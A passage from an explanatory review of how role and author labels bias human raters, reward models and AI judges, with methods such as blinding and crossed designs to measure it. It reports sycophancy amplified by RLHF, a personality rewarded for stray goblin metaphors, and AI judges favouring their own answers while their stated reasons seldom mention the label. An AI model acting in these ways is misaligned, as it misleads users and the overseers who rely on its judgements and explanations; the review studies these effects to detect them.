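The closest measurements concern instructions about what to judge. Siththaranjan and colleagues used the data from Anthropic's *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, in which raters chose the more helpful and honest reply in one half and the more harmless reply in the other. They trained one reward model on each half and one on both. They then tested the models on jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to trick a chatbot into a harmful answer, and on ordinary requests:

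| Raters' choices used for training | Harmful reply to a jailbreak scored above a safe one | More helpful reply identified |
|---|---:|---:|
| Helpfulness | 52% | 73% |
| Harmlessness | 4% | 50% |
| Both, criterion not recorded | 25% | 68% |

Anthropic's instructions to raters clearly affected the reward models, and the pooled model fell between the other two. However, the two halves of the data contain different conversations, which may account for some of the gap. A direct instruction to judge harmlessness is also much stronger than a title such as "companion", which leaves raters to work out the criteria themselves.

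Siththaranjan and colleagues also trained reward models that estimate a range of values for each answer instead of a single number. In one version, the text explained 89% of the variation in value for the helpfulness data and 77% for the harmlessness data, but only 53% for the two combined. A developer could use a drop like this as a sign that something unrecorded, possibly a role label, had affected the ratings, though it wouldn't identify the cause.

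In *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF*, Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues (2025) kept the items the same and changed only the question. Participants learned the scoring rules of a simple delivery game, in which a vehicle loses a point for each move and gains one for each coin and 50 for reaching its goal. They then compared pairs of short routes. The researchers asked one group "Which path do you prefer?", another which path had better immediate outcomes, and a third which path reflected better decision-making.

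The question about immediate outcomes moved choices slightly but reliably towards the route with more points (p < 0.05). The question about decision-making had no reliable effect. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues then learned a reward function from each group's choices and computed the best way to play under it. Either altered question, paired with a learning method that matched it, led to near-optimal play more often than the neutral question did.

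This experiment covers every step from wording to behaviour, but it had only nine people per group, used a map instead of text and included no role label. Its results were also less consistent in a version of the game with random events, where a question intended to encourage one way of judging routes significantly encouraged another. Developers who add a role to their instructions may find it equally hard to predict which judgements will change.

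### What a reward model uses in place of the label

Even with the label removed from the training data, the answers often reveal the role. Participants in Chi and colleagues' experiment could sometimes guess a chatbot's persona from its text, and a reward model can use the same clues. If companion answers in the training data tend to open with "I'm so glad you told me", the model may learn to give warmth more weight after that opening. That would help it predict the companion raters' choices, but it might also give warmth the same extra weight in a medical answer that opened the same way.

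A reward model could also learn to reward a phrase itself if raters compare answers with different labels and the phrase usually appears under the label they favour. Both outcomes follow from how reward models learn, though nobody has shown either with role labels.

Self-introductions are the best-studied clue of this kind. In *Detecting Prefix Bias in LLM-based Reward Models* (2025), Kumar, He and colleagues trained reward models on public preference data, then added short sentences such as "I am a woman." to the start of answers. One model, trained on data from a Reddit legal advice forum with upvotes standing in for preferences, scored an answer with that sentence above the identical answer without it in 98.8% of cases. When the two answers differed, the model normally picked the better one 79% of the time, but its accuracy fell by 18 percentage points when only the worse one began with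 "I am a woman."

The direction of the effect depended on the dataset. Reward models trained on all four of the Reddit forums in the study favoured "I am a woman." over both "I am a man." and no introduction. Those trained on Anthropic's data scored answers highest with no introduction. Kumar and colleagues suggest this is because machines wrote the answers in Anthropic's data, so a human introduction looked out of place. If so, "As a nurse" might raise an answer's score after training on one company's data and lower it after training on another's. Kumar and colleagues tested race and gender, but not occupations or chatbot roles.

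The evidence on claimed credentials comes from AI judges instead of trained reward models. *Assessing Judging Bias in Large Reasoning Models* (2025) added unwarranted claims of authority to wrong answers. The judges' accuracy stayed fairly stable on preference questions, but they were more easily misled on factual ones.

Specialist vocabulary may work like an implied credential. *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (2025) compared how often people and reward models preferred answers with added jargon, using 100 questions from Chatbot Arena, a site where users vote on chatbots' answers. The reward models favoured the jargon considerably more than people did. So even if human raters give a technical-sounding "doctor" only a small advantage, a reward model may give the same style a larger one.

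Tone is another likely stand-in for the role label, since people may expect a professional to sound sure. *One Bias After Another* (Fein, Lamparth and colleagues, 2026) tested five reward models, including the leader on a standard benchmark, by adding "I'm not entirely sure, but I think" to the start of some answers and leaving others direct. Hedging a correct answer reduced the models' accuracy by an average of 22.6%, and when both answers were wrong, all five models favoured the direct one. The models also rewarded or penalised text for resembling the style of particular language models. If each role uses a different underlying model, a reward model could therefore learn to recognise the role from the style. None of these results shows that role labels caused the biases.

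A reward model's higher scores for warmth may not come from its raters. Developers usually build reward models from existing language models, and Christian, Thompson and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining*, found that the starting model affects the scores. They examined ten leading reward models built on either Google's Gemma or Meta's Llama, comparing how each ranked one-word answers to a question about the greatest thing ever. Gemma-based models gave higher ranks to words about relationships, such as "love" and "friends", while Llama-based models gave higher ranks to words about achievement, such as "success" and "skills". The difference was medium-sized (0.40 to 0.43 standard deviations), and it also appeared when Christian and colleagues trained their own reward models with identical data and settings.

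Kumar and colleagues reached nearly the opposite conclusion about self-introductions. Before training, each language model had its own pattern of preferences, but after training on the Reddit data, their patterns were similar. The two studies measured different things, so training data may matter more for one feature and the starting model for another. A developer who suspects that companion labels made a reward model score warmth too highly would have to train a second reward model from the same starting model, using data collected without those labels, and compare the two.

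### How optimisation enlarges a small gap

Once the reward model is finished, the developer trains the chatbot to earn higher rewards while staying close to its original version. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, start from the exact solution to that problem:

new probability of an answer ∝ original probability × e^(β × reward)

The number β measures how strongly the developer optimises. Suppose the chatbot originally gives the two answers about the refund equally often, and the reward model has learned the pooled gap of 0.28. With β = 1, the chatbot gives the correct, cool answer 57% of the time, just as often as the pooled raters chose it. This rises to 80% with β = 5 and 94% with β = 10. At β = 10, the companion would give the warm answer only 6% of the time, even though its raters slightly preferred it.

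Some developers instead have the chatbot write several answers and keep the one the reward model scores highest. Then only the order of the scores matters. If the chatbot is equally likely to write A or B each time, a developer who generates four answers will keep A 94% of the time, even if A scores only 0.01 higher than B.

A rare flaw can stay rare even with a larger β. If the developer trained a reward model on the companion data alone, the gap would be −0.2. With β = 5, a chatbot that originally gave the warm but wrong answer 50% of the time would then give it 73% of the time, but one that originally gave it 2% of the time would give it only 5% of the time. Shapira and colleagues' formula for the change includes the factor p(1 − p), where p is the original share of answers with the flaw. Raters who undervalue correctness would therefore do less harm to a companion built on a model that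 rarely gets refund rules wrong.

Shapira and colleagues tested their theory on sycophancy, meaning agreement with a user's false belief. For each prompt, they generated 64 answers that agreed with the user's mistake and 64 that corrected it, and scored them with public reward models. On roughly 30–40% of prompts, the agreeing answers had the higher average reward. Keeping the highest-reward answer out of several made the chatbot agree more often on those prompts and less often on the others, as the theory predicts.

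The experiment measured amplification directly, but it started with trained reward models, so it doesn't show what their raters believed. If the result also holds for role labels, the direction of a small bias matters more than its size. A developer would need to know, for each kind of prompt, whether the label had caused the worse answer to get the higher average reward.

Penalising one proxy during training can push a model towards another. Lamparth and colleagues trained a small Llama model with a penalty for long answers. Its answers got shorter, but it also became overconfident and less accurate on open-ended factual questions. Without the penalty, confidence and accuracy stayed at their original levels. Similarly, penalising phrases such as "As a nurse" might produce a chatbot that merely sounds more like a nurse in other ways.

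### Reward models that receive the role

The pooled model fails because it has to use one gap for two roles. Giving it the role as an input would let it learn a gap of 0.8 for the assistant and −0.2 for the companion. This solves the problem if the gaps reflect what suits each role, but if they reflect rater bias, the reward model will accurately reproduce that bias for each role.

Giving a reward model the role also doesn't guarantee that the model will use it. Pitis and colleagues tested several models on pairs of answers where the better answer depends on the system prompt. An ordinary reward model chose correctly 52% of the time without the system prompt and 68% with it. Further training on their examples in which context reverses the preference raised its accuracy to 79%. When they told the ordinary model that they wanted bad examples and that it should rate poor answers higher, its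 ratings still matched people's usual preferences in 65% of comparisons from Chatbot Arena. The retrained model's ratings matched in 52%, but following the instruction would have put the figure far below 50%. These were 2024 models, and GPT-4 Turbo generated the training examples, so the results concern how the models use context, not how people respond to a role.

Ding and colleagues compared reward models on pairs of replies to prompts that included a system prompt describing a character. Three annotators had judged each pair with the character's profile in mind. Seventeen openly available reward models agreed with the annotators between 47% and 71% of the time (guessing would give 50%). Their model, RoleRM, trained on rankings by annotators who had read the profiles, agreed 88% of the time.

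The other models received the same profiles, so missing information about the role doesn't explain their low scores. But RoleRM could have outscored them without using the profiles well, by learning what annotators like in role-play generally, such as natural and vivid replies, and applying that to every character. Of the seven abilities tested, it scored lowest on staying in character (80%), which probably depends most on the profile.

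Removing the profile from the input would show how much it contributes. *Personalized RewardBench* (2026) does this for users' personas, training reward models with and without a summary of the user's tastes. The same comparison for the chatbot's persona would be more informative here.

A developer can also give the reward model a written principle instead of a role. The model in *RewardAnything* (2025) takes a principle, a prompt and a set of answers, and scores each answer by how well it follows the principle. A model given a role has to learn from raters what "companion" implies, including anything they get wrong, whereas a developer writing a principle can state that a companion should be warm but that accuracy matters as much as it does for an assistant. The developer could still choose a bad principle, but other people could read it and object, which is much harder when the importance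 of each quality is only implicit in thousands of raters' choices.

*Inference-Time Scaling for Generalist Reward Modeling* (2025) reports that principles the models wrote themselves barely improved their judgements, while a filtered set of principles improved them significantly. A reward model that had to turn the word "companion" into criteria on its own might therefore judge little better with that label than without it.

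Small differences in presentation can also have large effects on reward models. In *Better Reward Models Are Not Always Less Biased* (2026), five reward models scored between 42% and 59% on a set of moral-judgement items presented as responses to a fixed yes/no question, and between 69% and 79% on the same items when the instruction matched the task. A reward model that handles "You are a companion" sensibly could behave quite differently if the developer reworded the description, even if annotators would read both versions the same way.

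## Whether AI judges show the same effect

Developers now get much of their preference data from AI judges, which are language models that rate answers in place of people. These judges may well share the label effect, because they learn from human writing and often from human ratings. A judge's bias can also be harder to average out than a person's, because a developer may use one model for every comparison.

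Sun, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Label Effects*, gave people and AI judges the same test. They took answers to 150 health questions, some by human professionals and some by GPT-4o, and labelled them "Human Authored" or "AI-Generated" regardless of who had written them. The 40 human participants trusted answers slightly more with the human label. Their average ratings match those in *Understanding Trust Toward Human versus AI-generated Health Information*, so this is probably the same experiment and not a second confirmation. All eight AI judges also rated answers higher with the human label, and for most of them the difference was statistically reliable. Yet both people and AI judges gave higher ratings to the answers GPT-4o had actually written.

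AI judges don't always share people's biases, though. In *Label Over Logic?*, Nahar, Tripto and colleagues (2026) asked 505 people and three AI judges to assess comments containing logical fallacies. People fell for the fallacies more often when the comments were labeled as human-written, while the judges' assessments stayed comparatively stable. Two of those judges, GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, were also in the health experiment, so the task may matter more than the model. A judge can find a fallacy in the text itself, but how much to trust a health answer is partly a matter of opinion.

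### Labels that say which model wrote the answer

Saraf, Rezvani Boroujeni and colleagues (2025), in *Quantifying Label-Induced Bias in Large Language Model Self- and Cross-Evaluations*, used the names of real products. ChatGPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude Sonnet 4 each wrote a short blog post on ten topics. Each model then chose the best post on every topic, with its own among the candidates, and scored all the posts for quality. The posts carried no names, the true names or one of two sets of false names. Two of the judges chose their own posts this often:

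| Judge | No names | Own post labelled "Gemini" | Own post labelled "Claude" |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Gemini | 45% | 11% | 51% |
| Claude | 47% | 18% | 60% |

Gemini's preference for its own posts rose from 11% when they were labeled "Gemini" to 51% when they were labeled "Claude". It was 45% with no labels, so most of the increase came from removing an unpopular name. The other posts' labels changed at the same time, so part of the increase may be due to ChatGPT's posts being labeled "Gemini".

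The names changed quality scores by at most 12 points out of 100 but changed choices by up to 50 percentage points, probably because a small advantage can decide a close choice. The percentages are rough, since the paper tests only ten topics and gives no margins of error.

Because these names have reputations, the experiment can't show how a judge treats an answer simply for being its own. Chae, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges*, removed the names and the differences in writing style. They gave ten models a list of 200 one-sentence story elements and had each model pick the 20 it found most useful for a story, repeating this 30 times. The judges rated these selections from 1 to 7 on qualities such as originality and coherence. Every model chose from the same sentences, so no judge could recognise its own prose.

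Without labels, judges scored their own selections an average of 0.003 points higher. Chae and colleagues calculated this after adjusting for some models choosing better elements and some judges being more generous, and after dropping two judges that gave nearly everything the same scores. Before these changes, seven of the ten judges gave their own selections higher average scores.

They then paired selections that a judge had rated about equally and described each as "your own selection" or the work of "another language model". The "own" label raised scores by 0.43 points compared with the "other" label, and it made no difference whether the label was true. Compared with their unlabelled ratings, six judges raised scores for "own" and lowered them for "other". Claude Opus 4.7 and DeepSeek-V4-Pro only raised scores for "own", GPT-5.5 only lowered them for "other", and Llama 4 Maverick lowered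 them for both.

Chae and colleagues repeated the test with 90 research proposals, which another model had rewritten to even out the style. The "own" label raised novelty scores by 0.24 on a 10-point scale but lowered feasibility scores by 0.12. So a label doesn't necessarily raise a judge's scores for every quality, and a developer can't infer from a shift in overall scores how the scores for any particular quality changed.

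Ansari, Natarajan and colleagues (2026), in *The Judge Is Not Impartial*, left the text as it was. Eight models answered 620 questions from practising doctors, and the same eight models ranked all the answers to each question without knowing who had written them. Ansari and colleagues measured self-preference for each answer as

average rank from the other seven judges − rank from the model that wrote it

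On average, each judge ranked its own answers 1.22 places higher than the other seven judges ranked them. The gap varied widely by judge, from 0.32 for the smaller Qwen model to 2.94 for GPT-5.6 Sol. Removing the scoring criteria made little difference (1.26 on a sample of 100 questions).

Ansari and colleagues also ran the ranking for 200 of the questions with the true names showing. Self-preference fell from 1.24 to 1.15 positions. Most of it therefore doesn't depend on seeing the names and must come from something in the answers, possibly their style or mistakes that the judge shares. A model that wrongly classifies a drug as safe, for example, will recommend it and then rank that recommendation highly. The team had not finished its physicians' review of the answers, so the results can't separate these two explanations.

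### Why the three results differ

Self-preference, the measure used in the medical experiment, cannot detect the kind of effect that Saraf and colleagues found, so the small change in that experiment does not show that names hardly matter. Suppose the other judges place an answer fourth on average and the model that wrote it places it third, a self-preference of 1. If the name "Claude" then moves the answer up one place with every judge, the ranks become third and second, and self-preference is still 1. The measure therefore misses an effect of reputation that is the same for every judge, even when it changes which answer wins.

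This doesn't explain why the medical experiment and Chae and colleagues' study had different results, since a bonus for one's own work would not cancel out. One possible reason is that a judge may not recognise a product name as its own, whereas "your own selection" is unambiguous. The answers in the medical experiment also differed more in quality, with an average rank of 1.89 for Claude Opus 5's and 6.99 for the weakest model's. Chae and colleagues deliberately paired selections of equal quality, where a label can have the most influence. All the names in the medical experiment were also true, so any preference based on them would have favoured answers that the judge already preferred.

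### From authors to roles

All these labels describe an answer's author, and which model picked a set of story elements doesn't affect how good they are. A role label, however, can change what counts as a good answer, so a judge isn't necessarily biased if it scores the fraction reply lower when it's labeled as a tutor's than as a companion's. As with human raters, we can test for bias by checking whether the gap remains when the user's need is the same.

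There appears to be no published experiment in which AI judges rate the same answer once as a tutor's and once as a companion's. Ansari and colleagues told every model to answer as a specialist and every judge to act as an expert physician, but did not vary either instruction.

*The Judge Who Never Admits* (Marioriyad, Asgari and colleagues, 2026) comes closest to testing this, with the label "written by a human expert in the field". Six AI judges compared 100 pairs of answers to factual questions and 100 pairs of short stories twice, with the labels swapped the second time. On the factual questions, GPT-4o chose an answer 18 percentage points more often when it was labelled as an expert's and its rival as from an "unknown source" than when the labels were swapped. Replacing "expert" with plain "human" reduced the difference to 7 points. A claim of expertise therefore seems to add to the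 effect, but the expert label also implies a human author, which calling a chatbot a "nurse" does not.

The judges gave a reason for each choice, but only 0 to 2% of their explanations mentioned who had supposedly written the answer. A developer who looks for label effects in those explanations will miss nearly all of them. Sun, Dillion and colleagues found that statements about quality raised both people's and language models' ratings of equally good suggestions, and they describe the models' adjustments as consistent and traceable. That may be true of the scores in a controlled experiment even if the models' stated reasons don't reveal the effect.

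A label can also affect individual answers more than the average suggests. *Same Text, Different Filename* (2026) put author labels in file names and had AI judges score 90 texts 12 times under each label. Overall, the judges slightly preferred texts labeled as human-written to those labeled as written by language models, but the label often had a larger effect that varied with the text. A "companion" label could likewise raise the scores of some answers and lower those of others, changing many pairwise choices without changing the average score.

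### Judges that receive a written character

Some developers deliberately tell the judge about the chatbot's character. Anthropic described such a method for an earlier version of Claude. The chatbot writes messages a user might send that relate to a character trait, then reads a description of the trait and writes several responses to each message. It ranks these responses by how well they fit the description, and Anthropic trains a preference model (also called a reward model) on the rankings. The judge knows that it wrote every response, so any preference for its own work should apply equally to all of them and not affect the ranking.

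The written description of the character has since become much longer. *Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026) describes the values and behaviour that Anthropic intends for Claude, and states that the document "plays a crucial role in our training process". According to InfoQ's *Anthropic Releases Updated Constitution for Claude* (2026), that role includes generating example conversations and rankings of responses. In this kind of training, judges are meant to use their knowledge of the role and prefer the response closer to the description, as were the human annotators who ranked role-play replies.

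A judge can also learn the description during training. On its alignment science blog, Anthropic reports that examples of good behaviour were often not enough, and that its best methods included training Claude on richer descriptions of its overall character. If a developer uses such a model as a judge, it may apply the description even when the prompt leaves it out.

Rewarding a chatbot for playing a character can also reward habits that nobody intended. OpenAI offered a "Nerdy" personality for ChatGPT, which was instructed to "undercut pretension through playful use of language". In *Where the goblins came from*, OpenAI says it unknowingly gave high rewards to metaphors about goblins and other creatures while training this personality. According to Gizmodo's *The Goblins Came Back to Haunt Us*, the company found the cause by comparing answers with and without the creature words. One reward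 signal gave higher scores to answers containing those words than to otherwise similar answers. The Decoder's *ChatGPT's goblin obsession may be hilarious* reports that the Nerdy personality produced 2.5% of responses but 66.7% of the mentions of goblins. Nerdy responses therefore averaged nearly 80 times as many mentions as other responses, though the habit still spread to other personalities.

A stray mention of goblins is harmless, but the same process could reward a confident tone in a "doctor" or agreement in a "companion". The effect may also depend on the model doing the judging. *Beyond Fixed Psychological Personas* (2026) gave three reward models identical answers with different descriptions of the user. One model gave its highest scores when the user was described as distressed and vulnerable, and another gave its lowest. A user's state can legitimately change how good an answer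 is, but at least one of these two models must be wrong.

### Would the character also change judgements of correctness?

Professional titles can change which answer a language model chooses. *Who Endorsed It?* (Mammen, Joswin and Venkitachalam, 2026) tested 11 models on multiple-choice questions followed by a line such as "A Board-Certified Physician thinks the answer is B". A small version of DeepSeek-R1 got 54% of one set of medical questions right with no endorsement. Its score fell to 52% when the line attributed a wrong answer to a first-year medical student, and to 19% when it attributed one to a physician. But the models were answering questions themselves rather than rating responses. Deferring to a physician is also often sensible for a model that is unsure, whereas a description of a chatbot's character doesn't indicate which answer is right.

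To test whether a character description distorts scores for correctness, an experimenter could write four replies to the child's sum, with a patient and a curt version for each of two answers, 7/8 and 5/8. The judge would mark only whether the arithmetic is right, first with no description and then with a description of a patient tutor. The tutor's character doesn't affect whether the arithmetic is right, so the marks should stay the same.

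Suppose instead that the judge accepts the patient wrong reply 5% of the time without the description and 15% of the time with it, while the curt wrong reply stays at 5%. The description has led the judge to count patience as accuracy. If the judge accepts both wrong replies more often with the description, either the description has made it more lenient in general or the longer prompt has made it less accurate. Replacing the description with an irrelevant text of the same length would help distinguish these two explanations. A description that stresses honesty might make the judge stricter.

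Current models would rarely get this sum wrong, so a real test would need questions that are hard for the judge, such as ones about unusual drug doses. Chae and colleagues note that nobody knows whether their labels would have an effect on questions with verifiable answers. Nahar and colleagues' judges were stable, which is a reason to expect less distortion on such questions.

The experimenter should also ask the judge to rank the four replies overall. A judge might correctly mark the patient reply of 5/8 as wrong but still rank it above the curt reply of 7/8, because the description has made patience count for more. That judge would need different instructions about how much correctness matters. If a judge accepted 5/8 as right, the arithmetic would need a separate check.

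## Separating the label from the answer by blinding and crossed designs

Blinding means keeping the chatbot's role from the rater, so that the role label can't affect the rating. The developer has to remove the chatbot's name from the screen and its role from the instructions, the system prompt, the file names, the chatbot's introduction of itself and the rating questions, such as the one about customer assistants that InstructGPT's labelers saw.

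The best-known blinded ratings come from Chatbot Arena, a site now called Arena. A visitor writes a prompt, compares answers from "Model A" and "Model B", votes, and only then sees the models' names. According to Arena's *FAQ*, the rankings exclude votes cast after the names appear and votes from a separate mode in which visitors choose the models. Visitors can still ask a model who it is. *Chatbot Arena* (2024) describes how the site originally filtered out conversations containing words such as "GPT" or "Anthropic". By July 2025 the site was finding prompts that try to expose a model's identity with a language model, which flagged fewer than 4% of votes, according to LMArena's *Leaderboard Changelog* (2025). A developer could filter out conversations that reveal a chatbot's role in the same way, though company names are easier to search for than every phrase that might reveal a role such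 as nurse.

### Asking raters to guess

To check whether blinding worked, the developer can ask raters to guess the role. The question should come after the ratings, because asking earlier would make raters think about the role while they judge. Clinical trials use the same check, and Muñoz Laguna, Kolahi and Bang (2025), in *Unmasking three blinding indices for randomized controlled trials*, compare ways to score the guesses. One of them, the Bang index, is easy to adapt. For raters who saw a tutor's answers, it is

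share who guess "tutor" − share who guess "companion"

If 50% guess "tutor", 20% guess "companion" and 30% say they don't know, the index is 0.30. An index of zero means right and wrong guesses are equally common. Researchers often treat blinding as successful if the index is within 0.2 of zero, or 0.3 by a looser standard, but Muñoz Laguna and colleagues advise against relying too much on such cutoffs.

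The developer needs raters' guesses for both roles. In one acupuncture trial, all 42 patients who received real acupuncture guessed correctly, which gives a blinding index of 1 and looks like a complete failure of blinding. But 19 of the 21 patients who received sham acupuncture also thought it was real. Since the two groups believed nearly the same thing, their beliefs could not explain much of any difference in their results. Likewise, raters who assume every chatbot is a tutor will guess correctly for all the tutor's answers without having recognised the role.

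How well people guess the hidden label varies greatly between studies. In *Benchmarking Motivational Interviewing Competence of Large Language Models* (2026), two experts tried to identify the AI counsellors from counselling transcripts. They marked 57% and 60% of the transcripts from two AI models as AI, but also 51% of those from human counsellors, so blinding was almost fully effective. In *Is Human-Like Text Liked by Humans?* (2025), 19 annotators told human from AI text with 87.6% accuracy across nine languages, so hiding the author from them would have achieved little. Chi and colleagues' participants fall between these extremes, guessing a chatbot's persona correctly somewhat more often than chance.

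A correct guess about the role doesn't prove that the rating was biased. A rater may first judge that a reply teaches well and then guess "tutor" for that reason. A rater may also recognise the role and ignore it. In *Can LLMs Address Mental Health Questions?* (2025), participants' ability to tell therapists' answers from AI answers did not reliably predict their ratings (p = 0.27), although this doesn't rule out a small effect.

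### Recognising a chatbot by its style

Software can recognise a chatbot from its writing alone. In *Idiosyncrasies in Large Language Models*, Sun, Yin and colleagues (2025) trained a classifier on 10,000 answers from each of five chatbots, including ChatGPT and Claude. It identified the source of new answers correctly 97.1% of the time, against 20% by chance. In a test with four smaller models, accuracy was 96.3%. It fell to 93.0% when the researchers asked for answers of no more than 100 words, and to 91.4% when they asked for plain text. Accuracy stayed above 90% when another model rephrased the answers.

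This matters for Arena because its rankings depend on voters not knowing which model they are judging. *Exploring and Mitigating Adversarial Manipulation of Voting-Based Leaderboards* (2025) found that simple word features could identify most of the models tested with about 95% accuracy. On prompts from Arena, Cho and Kim (2026) report in *InterPol* that such features reached only 70% to 89%, where chance is 50%, but their trained detector reached 91% to 100%. *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier* (2026) states that because Arena's verdicts are blind, "a person cannot judge a model by its reputation". That claim is too strong if some voters can recognise a model by its style.

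Still, these classifiers were trained on many answers marked with their source, and most visitors to Arena were not. The classifiers' accuracy indicates how much information about the source the text contains, but it doesn't measure how much of that information people use. Paid annotators see far more answers than visitors do and may recognise more of them, which is another reason to ask annotators to guess the source.

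AI judges are probably harder to blind than people. In *Frontier models need only one text*, Desai, Bölöni-Turgut and colleagues (2026) asked models who wrote a single text, without giving them a list of candidates. Claude Opus 5.5 named the right company for 98% of the texts generated by models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google. For models from eight other developers, accuracy was at most 35%. Recognition would help explain why the judges tested by Ansari and colleagues favoured their own answers with the names hidden, and why showing the names made so little difference, although a judge that can name the source when asked doesn't necessarily identify it while rating.

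These figures are for different models, whereas a tutor and a companion may be the same model with different instructions. Models from one family are harder to tell apart: Sun, Yin and colleagues' classifier identified which of four sizes of Qwen2.5 had written an answer only 59.8% of the time, against 25% by chance. A persona might be easier to recognise than a size, because the developer has told the model to write differently. Rewriting all the answers in a neutral style would remove some clues, but it could also remove the warmth that makes a companion's answer good, and raters would be judging answers that no user will see.

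### When raters need to know the role

Some tasks make no sense without the role, as when LaMDA's raters had to know that the chatbot was supposed to be a mountain. For a tutor or a bank's assistant, the developer can often replace the role's name with the requirements it implies. Instead of "study tutor", the instructions could say that the child has an exam tomorrow, wants to do the next sum alone and should get hints before the answer.

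Raters will often guess that this describes a tutor, but they can rely on the developer's account of what the child needs instead of their own idea of what tutors are like. The method works less well for a chatbot that plays a known character such as Harry Potter, because a short list of requirements can't replace the character's name.

Even with perfect blinding, the developer doesn't learn how much the label would have changed the ratings. The size of that effect matters if some data was collected before blinding began, or if the product's users will see the label. Measuring it requires showing raters the labels and varying them independently of the text.

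### Every answer under every label

A crossed design does this by showing each answer under each label. Suppose a tutor chatbot wrote answer X and a companion chatbot wrote answer Y, and that raters gave these invented average scores out of 7:

| Answer | Labelled "tutor" | Labelled "companion" | Label effect |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| X | 5.4 | 4.8 | 0.6 |
| Y | 5.2 | 4.6 | 0.6 |
| X minus Y | 0.2 | 0.2 | – |

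If the developer had collected ratings only under each answer's own label, X would have scored 5.4 and Y 4.6. The label accounts for 0.6 of that 0.8 difference and the text for 0.2, but the developer could not have worked out this split without the other two scores.

In this table the label adds the same amount to both answers' scores, so its effect would cancel out when raters compare the answers under the same label. If Y had scored 5.4 instead of 4.6 as a companion's answer, the tutor label would still raise X's score by 0.6 but would lower Y's by 0.2. The difference between these effects, 0.8, is called an interaction. X would beat Y by 0.2 when both were labelled "tutor" and lose by 0.6 when both were labelled "companion", so the label would change the pairwise data too.

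An interaction like this could mean that Y suits a companion, which is role fit, or that the companion label made raters care less about a mistake in Y. Repeating the experiment with the user's need stated would help distinguish these explanations. A developer should also check whether scores are near the top of the scale, where a label has little room to raise a good answer's score and can seem to help only the worse answer.

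Even without an interaction, the 0.6 might not be a bias, because X and Y might both explain the method patiently, and raters might reasonably value patient explanation more from a tutor.

Each rater should see a given answer under only one label, because someone who reads the same text twice will notice what the experiment is about. The developer should assign the labels at random. Some answers need editing first. For example, a reply that opens with "As your tutor" can't plausibly be labeled "companion", so the developer would have to cut those words from every copy.

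### Physicians' and ChatGPT's answers

Ruben, Blanch-Hartigan and Hall (2025), in *What is Artificial Intelligence (AI) “Empathy”?*, used a crossed design with medical advice. They took 65 patients' questions from a Reddit forum, each with one answer from a physician and one from ChatGPT. Each participant read one question and one answer, imagined being the patient, and rated the answer from 1 to 5. The researchers told participants that the answer came from a physician or from a chatbot, whichever had really written it. The analysis covered 1,454 people in the United States:

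| Rating | ChatGPT's text, labelled "physician" | ChatGPT's text, labelled "chatbot" | Physician's text, labelled "physician" | Physician's text, labelled "chatbot" |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Empathy | 3.65 | 3.30 | 2.58 | 2.33 |
| Quality | 4.19 | 3.94 | 3.22 | 3.10 |
| Trust | 3.94 | 3.58 | 3.12 | 2.76 |

The text affected ratings more than the label did. ChatGPT's answers scored 1.02 points higher for empathy than the physicians' answers when averaged over the two labels, while the physician label added 0.30 points when averaged over the two texts. For trust, the text made a difference of 0.82 points and the label 0.36.

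Accurate labels would have hidden part of ChatGPT's lead. When correctly labeled, ChatGPT's text scored 3.30 for empathy and the physicians' text scored 2.58, a gap of 0.72 instead of 1.02. The labels in the invented example had the opposite effect, exaggerating the difference between the texts.

Ruben and colleagues found no reliable interaction on any of their five ratings. One rating measured how much participants would like a doctor to respond this way, and the physician label raised it by 0.41 for ChatGPT's text but by 0.19 for the physicians' text. That difference could be due to chance, or it could be a real interaction that the study was too small to confirm.

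A more serious problem is that exclusions may have left groups that differed in more than the label. Ruben and colleagues recruited 2,484 people and dropped those who failed an attention check, could not summarise the question or named the wrong source. This left 978 people who had read the physician label and only 476 who had read the chatbot label. If the researchers assigned the labels equally often, they kept about 79% of the physician group and only 38% of the chatbot group. People who doubted that a chatbot had written the answer may have been more likely to be excluded. A safer analysis would also report the results for everyone assigned to each label.

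The labels in this experiment also contrasted a human with a machine, not two titles for the same chatbot, and participants scored one answer at a time instead of choosing between two.

### Swapping labels in forced choices

Haverals and Martin (2025), in *The human-authorship halo*, tested labels on choices. They used passages from *Exercises in Style*, in which the French writer Raymond Queneau retells one trivial story in 99 ways, and had GPT-4 write its own versions of 30 of them. In each pair, 556 people picked the passage that better matched a given style. They chose GPT-4's passage this often:

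| Labels | People | 13 AI judges |
|---|---:|---:|
| None | 55.3% | 49.4% |
| Correct | 47.8% | 29.8% |
| Swapped | 61.5% | 64.1% |

Swapping the labels shifted people's choices by 13.7 percentage points. The average of the correct and swapped results is 54.7%, almost the same as the 55.3% without labels. For the AI judges, the average is 47.0%, compared with 49.4% without labels. A developer who has to show labels can therefore bring the overall result close to the blind one by giving each label to each answer equally often. The individual choices will still be biased, which will add noise to the training data of a reward model that uses them.

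One of the 30 styles, the lipogram, shows how a label can change which qualities count. A lipogram avoids a particular letter, here "e". Queneau's version (in English translation) never uses it, while GPT-4's uses it nine times. The AI judges chose GPT-4's version 29% of the time with correct labels and 64% with swapped ones, so they apparently penalized the broken rule less when the text was labeled as human. People chose it 39% of the time with correct labels and 18% with swapped ones, but each group had only about 30 people, so that change may be due to chance. Showing human raters answers with wrong sums, as in the test proposed for AI judges, could show whether a role label makes them more forgiving.

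A label effect of a few percentage points takes a lot of data to detect. Suppose the developer puts "tutor" on one answer in each pair, chosen at random, and "companion" on the other. If the labels have no effect, the answer labelled "tutor" will win 50% of the time, however good or bad the answers are. The number of comparisons needed to detect a rise to 55% is

n = [(1.96 × 0.5 + 0.84 × √(0.55 × 0.45)) / 0.05]² ≈ 780

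The 1.96 sets the risk of a false alarm at 5%, and the 0.84 gives an 80% chance of detecting the rise if it is real. Larger effects need far fewer comparisons. Ansari and colleagues calculated that about 114 would give a 90% chance of detecting a win rate of 65%.

Testing whether a shared label changes raters' choices takes more data, because the developer has to compare one group of raters who see "tutor" on both answers with another group who see "companion" on both. Detecting a difference between 50% and 55% would take about 1,565 comparisons in each group.

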